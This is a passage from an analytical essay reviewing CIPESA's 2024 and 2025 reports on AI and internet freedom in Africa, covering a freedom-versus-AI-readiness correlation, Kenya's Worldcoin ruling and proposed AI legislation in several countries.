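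Language is a simpler case, because most speakers would gain from better tools. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on Internet Governance, Platform Accountability, and AI at FIFAfrica 2025* reports that participants at CIPESA's 2025 forum described the absence of large language models in indigenous African languages as a symptom of exclusion. "Absence" is a little too strong, since CIPESA lists InkubaLM, a model made for several African languages. CIPESA also cites the United Nations' 2025 *Human Development Report*, which found that the most popular chatbots reflect the cultures of highly developed countries more than those of poorer ones.

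AI could help people get loans or shut them out. In South Africa, the phone company MTN and the credit bureau TransUnion offer a score that uses call records to assess people with little or no credit history. Some of them may get their first loan this way, but a person who shares a phone with relatives might look like a bad risk. CIPESA writes that biased systems lead to discrimination in credit, social protection and healthcare. However, its section on bias does not describe anyone who was wrongly refused a service, and the one source it cites there is about sexual and reproductive health. The danger is real, but this evidence does not show how common such discrimination is in the 14 countries.

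There is firmer evidence that many people are excluded because they are offline. CIPESA cites a 32% gap between men and women in mobile internet use in Sub-Saharan Africa. Offline people contribute little to the data that AI learns from, and they cannot use a WhatsApp chatbot.

### Do democracies get better results from AI?

Nanfuka claims that AI generally turns out better in strong democracies. CIPESA's editors similarly call civic freedoms and good governance "essential ingredients for effective AI innovation, development and governance". The report's figures allow a rough test of this idea.

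The table below compares three of them. The first is Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* score for 2025, which rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. The second is Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index for 2024, also out of 100, which covers government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The third is the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation and ethics.

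| Country | Freedom | Government AI readiness | IMF AI preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 81 | 52.91 | 0.50 |
| Ghana | 80 | 43.30 | 0.43 |
| Namibia | 73 | 33.28 | 0.42 |
| Senegal | 69 | 46.11 | 0.40 |
| Kenya | 51 | 43.56 | 0.45 |
| Nigeria | 44 | 43.33 | 0.34 |
| Tunisia | 44 | 43.68 | 0.47 |
| Mozambique | 41 | 24.22 | 0.26 |
| Uganda | 34 | 34.63 | 0.35 |
| Zimbabwe | 26 | 32.59 | 0.30 |
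| Rwanda | 21 | 51.25 | 0.44 |
| Egypt | 18 | 55.63 | 0.39 |
| Ethiopia | 18 | 38.34 | 0.25 |
| Cameroon | 15 | 33.46 | 0.34 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation ranks the countries from 1 to 14 on each measure, giving tied countries the average of their ranks, then squares the difference between each country's two ranks. If there are *n* countries and the squares add up to *S*, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

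For freedom and government readiness, the squared rank differences add up to 385, so the correlation is 1 − 2,310/2,730, or about 0.15. For freedom and the IMF's index, they add up to 180, which gives about 0.60. Freer countries tend to do better on the IMF's index, but freedom is only weakly related to government readiness.

The correlation is low mainly because of Egypt, which ties for 12th on freedom but ranks first on government readiness. Without Egypt, it rises from 0.15 to 0.36. Namibia ranks third on freedom but 12th on readiness. The two countries are much closer on the IMF's index, where Namibia is sixth and Egypt eighth, perhaps partly because Oxford Insights looks more directly at what governments have done about AI. Egypt had already published two national AI strategies, while Namibia was still working on its first. With only 14 countries, one unusual case or a different choice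 of index can change the correlation.

Neither figure settles Nanfuka's claim, because readiness is not the same as respect for rights. A government can use good infrastructure and skilled engineers to improve clinics or to track its critics, and Egypt's score of 55.63 is compatible with either. The figures are more of a problem for the editors' claim about innovation, because Egypt and Rwanda combine low freedom with high government readiness, and Egypt also ranks third of the 14 countries on the Global Innovation Index. Civic freedom may help a country develop AI, but it does not seem to be essential.

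To test Nanfuka's claim properly, researchers would have to compare outcomes, such as how often police use facial recognition against protesters in freer and less free countries of similar wealth. A good argument for her claim is that in a democracy, journalists can expose a harmful system and courts can stop it, as Kenya's High Court did when it ruled against Worldcoin's mass collection of biometric data.

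But democracies also buy surveillance technology. CIPESA lists both Ghana and South Africa, the two freest countries in the study, as places with smart city surveillance. Freedom can decline quickly. Among the 72 countries covered in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), Kenya had the largest fall in internet freedom between June 2024 and May 2025. A country's democratic record when it installs cameras is therefore a poor guarantee of how its government will use them later.

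## The call for AI laws and the response to it

CIPESA's main proposal in the 2025 edition is that African countries should pass comprehensive AI laws. As of September 2025, none of the 14 countries in the study had an AI-specific law.

Most of the countries had official documents on AI. Rwanda adopted a national AI policy in 2023, Ethiopia did so in 2024, and Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria have published strategies. CIPESA calls such documents "soft law" because they are not binding and often lack a clear timetable or means of enforcement. Governments can also drop them easily, as Ghana did when it shelved its strategy for 2023–2033 and started work on another. Human rights appear in these documents more and more often, but usually come second to economic growth.

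The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has the same weakness. It encourages governments to build human rights into their national rules, but they still have to write and pass those rules. In March 2025, the Union's Peace and Security Council called for an African Charter on AI. CIPESA lists several other continental agreements on data, cybersecurity and digital trade, and warns that they will do little good unless countries ratify them, align their laws with them and fund the work.

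The 14 countries' enforceable rules for AI come from general laws on data protection, cybercrime, copyright and consumer rights. Data protection law is usually the most useful of these, but Mozambique and Namibia had none. CIPESA considers the general laws a stopgap. They often cover consent and automated decisions, but are too vague to settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm, or how fully a company must explain an algorithm's decision.

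### What Kenya's Worldcoin ruling achieved

A data protection law can still be powerful. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives them a digital identity. In Kenya, it also gave them cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). It registered over 350,000 Kenyans within a week of launching there, a quarter of its customers worldwide, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*.

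The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates on constitutional rights, and four other organisations took the companies behind the project to court. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Aburili of the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had broken the Data Protection Act and violated the constitutional right to privacy. They had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, as the Act requires, and had not obtained valid consent. The judge doubted that poor people could freely refuse the money, and found no evidence that the companies had adequately explained the long-term risks of handing over biometric data. The companies also had not shown that they met the legal conditions for sending the data abroad.

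The judge gave the companies seven days to delete the data under the supervision of Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner. She also barred them from collecting more without an adequate assessment, or with consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency. According to RegTech Africa, the regulator later said that the companies had erased all the iris scans. The Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion.

The case also shows how weak the regulator was on its own. In June 2022, the Commissioner had told the companies to restrict their data processing, and they replied that they would carry on. The judgment came almost three years later. Prosecutors had closed their own inquiry without any police action, according to The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data*. The High Court of Kenya declined to order the state to publish guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, because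 the Commissioner was already seeking legislation, although the newspaper reported that the judge had made that order. The Commissioner had also told the court that the Act needed amending to keep up with new technology.

Worldcoin was a fairly easy case for this Act, which is meant to control how organisations collect personal data. The Act would be much less useful to a satirist whose post an automated moderation system had deleted, or to a politician imitated in a deepfake.

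CIPESA finds that regulators across the study countries lack the money, staff and technical expertise to audit complex AI systems. They also lack political independence, and their responsibilities overlap. In Nigeria, for example, three bodies share the work without clear roles. Some institutions, such as Egypt's Responsible AI Centre, have been planned but not set up. CIPESA gives no budgets or staff numbers to support its finding about resources, so it is hard to tell which regulators are worst off.

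### What CIPESA wants governments to do

CIPESA proposes AI laws that would require transparency and human oversight, make clear who is liable for harm, and give people a right to redress. The laws would also prohibit some uses of AI, including social scoring and biometric categorisation. In social scoring, an authority rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them accordingly. Biometric categorisation uses faces or other bodily data to infer sensitive traits such as ethnicity.

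The proposed limit on live facial recognition is weaker. CIPESA would prohibit police from using it "without judicial oversight", so they could still scan the faces in a crowd if a judge allowed it. The strength of this safeguard would depend on whether judges can refuse the police.

CIPESA also wants mandatory human rights impact assessments for all high-risk AI systems, particularly in the public sector. Before a city connected its cameras to a face database, for example, officials would have to study whom the software might misidentify and whether the system would deter people from protesting. Governments would have to publish the results and take them into account. The recommendation does not define "high-risk" or explain what should happen if an assessment finds serious harm but the government still wants to go ahead.

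Independent bodies would enforce the rules, and could audit systems, investigate violations and handle complaints. These could be new AI commissions or existing data protection authorities with more money and staff. Governments would also publish information about the AI they buy, including its purpose and the safeguards on its use. This is one of the more practical proposals, because journalists and campaigners could use the information even where the regulator was weak.

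CIPESA asks companies to disclose the sources of their training data, submit high-impact systems to independent audits, and publish figures on content removals and government requests for users' data. It also asks them to label AI-generated content and respond promptly to reports of harmful posts from Africa. It recommends that civil society groups document abuses, challenge them in court and teach the public about AI. For the media, the executive summary recommends verification tools, training and newsroom policies on AI. In the fuller list at the end of the edition, most of the text under the heading for journalists is the advice for universities, apparently by mistake.

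CIPESA asked for much less regulation of AI in the 2024 edition. It recommended laws on the use of technology, including AI, in elections, along with regular audits and impact assessments of any AI governments used to run them. It asked election commissions to publish independent audits of their technology, and telecoms companies to resist unlawful orders to shut down the internet. It also told parliaments to repeal or amend laws that restrict digital rights, and judges to check government actions that threaten those rights. The 2025 edition's list for governments does not repeat the call for repeal, and there is no separate list for judges, although CIPESA now relies on them to control live facial recognition. CIPESA should have kept the older advice, because a new AI law would operate alongside existing repressive laws.

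### The case for waiting

In practice, most of the 14 governments have put strategy, investment and existing law before new legislation. This is reasonable for countries with little AI of their own. According to CIPESA, Africa has only 1% of the world's computing capacity, and its AI postgraduates are ten times more likely to work in the Global North because the pay is better. CIPESA criticises dependence on foreign companies, but rules that make AI more expensive to build could add to it.

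In *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Nyongesa (2026) makes this argument about Kenya, where Senator Karen Nyamu has proposed an AI law. He warns that a student with a small digital project could face rules designed for billion-dollar companies. According to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, Nyamu replies that the bill will not limit the use of AI, and that nobody foresaw AI's effects when parliament passed the existing laws.

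The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u agree with CIPESA that Africa needs AI legislation, but they fear it would go unenforced. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), they point out that many countries have passed data protection laws without setting up a regulator or giving it enough resources. They also object to copying the European Union, whose AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk and imposes requirements on less dangerous ones. Many African countries lack the EU's well-funded regulators and its large number of consumers who know their rights.

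CIPESA also tells governments not to copy and paste foreign laws, but its three examples of practices to prohibit all closely resemble ones that the EU's AI Act bans.

The objection about enforcement is serious for CIPESA because its own findings support it. If a data protection authority cannot audit an AI system today, a new law will not give it the engineers to do so. If no qualified person checks an impact assessment, officials can use it to justify a decision they have already made. For Mozambique and Namibia, a data protection law with a properly funded regulator would probably be a better first step than a comprehensive AI law. CIPESA's proposal allows for this, since it would let governments strengthen existing authorities.

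But waiting also has drawbacks, because governments are already installing facial recognition, and it is easier to set conditions before they sign a contract than after the cameras are up. A short law requiring police to get a judge's permission and publish what they buy would not burden a student using a chatbot.

### Kenya's bill and the risk of misuse

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would put several of CIPESA's ideas into practice. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), it would create an AI Commissioner with the power to inspect systems, demand information and impose fines. Organisations would have to assess the effects of high-risk AI on human rights before using it. The Commissioner would review the assessments for public-sector systems and keep a public register of high-risk AI, but the digest does not mention a duty to publish the assessments.

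The Commissioner's independence is less secure. The Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the President would nominate one for parliament to approve. But the President could dismiss the Commissioner, on a minister's recommendation, for reasons that include "incompetence". Even with the chance to present a defence first, the Commissioner might hesitate to fine the police or a ministry. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya moves to create AI watchdog* notes how much power the bill would give to a single presidential appointee.

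The government may also have a loophole. Using AI that poses an unacceptable risk would be a crime "except in circumstances prescribed by regulations", which a minister would write in consultation with the Commissioner. The digest describes such systems only as posing "severe threats" and does not name social scoring or live facial recognition.

Another offence poses the greatest risk to free expression. A person could go to prison for up to two years for distributing AI content that uses someone's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if it causes or is likely to cause "harm, misinformation, defamation or infringement of privacy". This could help a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video. It could also apply to the Kenyan protesters who made AI images to ridicule politicians, since few politicians would consent to being ridiculed and the digest lists no exception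 for satire.

In the 2024 edition, CIPESA warned that governments regularly use laws on online content to silence critics and opponents. According to THISDAY's *How Paradigm Initiative Shaped Digital Rights Inclusion across Africa in 2025* (2026), Paradigm Initiative reported a surge in vague cybercrime and cybersecurity laws in 2025, which increased the risk of surveillance and censorship. Yet in the 2025 edition, CIPESA itself recommends prohibiting "manipulative deepfakes" without defining them, so a government that jails journalists could define the term to suit itself.

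Limits on what the state may do with AI are much harder to use against critics than limits on what citizens may post. CIPESA's proposals on procurement, impact assessments and police surveillance mostly limit the state, so the case for them is stronger than the case for limiting posts.

### Legal changes up to late 2026

Kenya's AI bill had its first reading in April 2026 and was still awaiting its second at the end of August, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). Ethiopia had also tabled a draft AI law by June, allAfrica reports, and Egypt was considering legislation.

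Nigeria had not passed a standalone AI law by August 2026, according to Buza and Taha's *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (2026). *Nigeria moves to regulate AI* explains that the proposed National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would require impact assessments for AI in areas such as finance and public services, and would let regulators audit algorithms and suspend systems that break the rules. Nigeria's record is a reason for caution, since IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* lists four earlier AI bills, the first of which dates from 2021 and never passed.

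South Africa is still working on a national AI policy. In April, Whitehead's *South Africa's Draft national AI policy* (2026) called the government's new draft a turning point for organisations that use AI. By November officials were rewriting the draft, and they told parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new version, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). Members of parliament are now considering a dedicated AI act.

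Two of the less free countries have added to their soft law and institutions. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November, as Whitehead reported in *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (2026). Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June. Whitehead's *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (2026) calls it the first dedicated AI institution in Africa, but Ethiopia already had an AI institute when CIPESA published the 2025 edition.

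### How others received the two editions

Much of the coverage repeats what CIPESA wrote. The Press Council of South Africa's *Digital authoritarianism a growing concern* describes the 2024 edition partly in phrases from its executive summary. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's listing for that edition also takes its description from the summary. For 2025, CADE's *2025 State of Internet Freedom in Africa report is out* makes many of the same points as Nanfuka's launch article, including the benefits for tax collection and the warnings about surveillance. These pages helped to publicise the findings without checking them.

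The Global Network Initiative made more use of the 2025 edition, citing it as evidence that AI is advancing rapidly in Africa. But the citation appears in an account of CIPESA's own forum, so it is not an independent assessment either.

Jimmy Kainja, who has contributed to the series himself, criticizes its changing themes, but his criticism concerns CIPESA's priorities, not the accuracy of its findings. None of these responses disputes a particular finding or re-examines a case, so none mentions errors such as the reference to Cameroonian elections that never took place.

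There is also no good evidence that the 2025 edition has influenced legislation. Kenya's bill includes human rights impact assessments and an oversight body, as CIPESA recommended, but its risk categories follow the European model. The senator could have reached these ideas without reading CIPESA's work.
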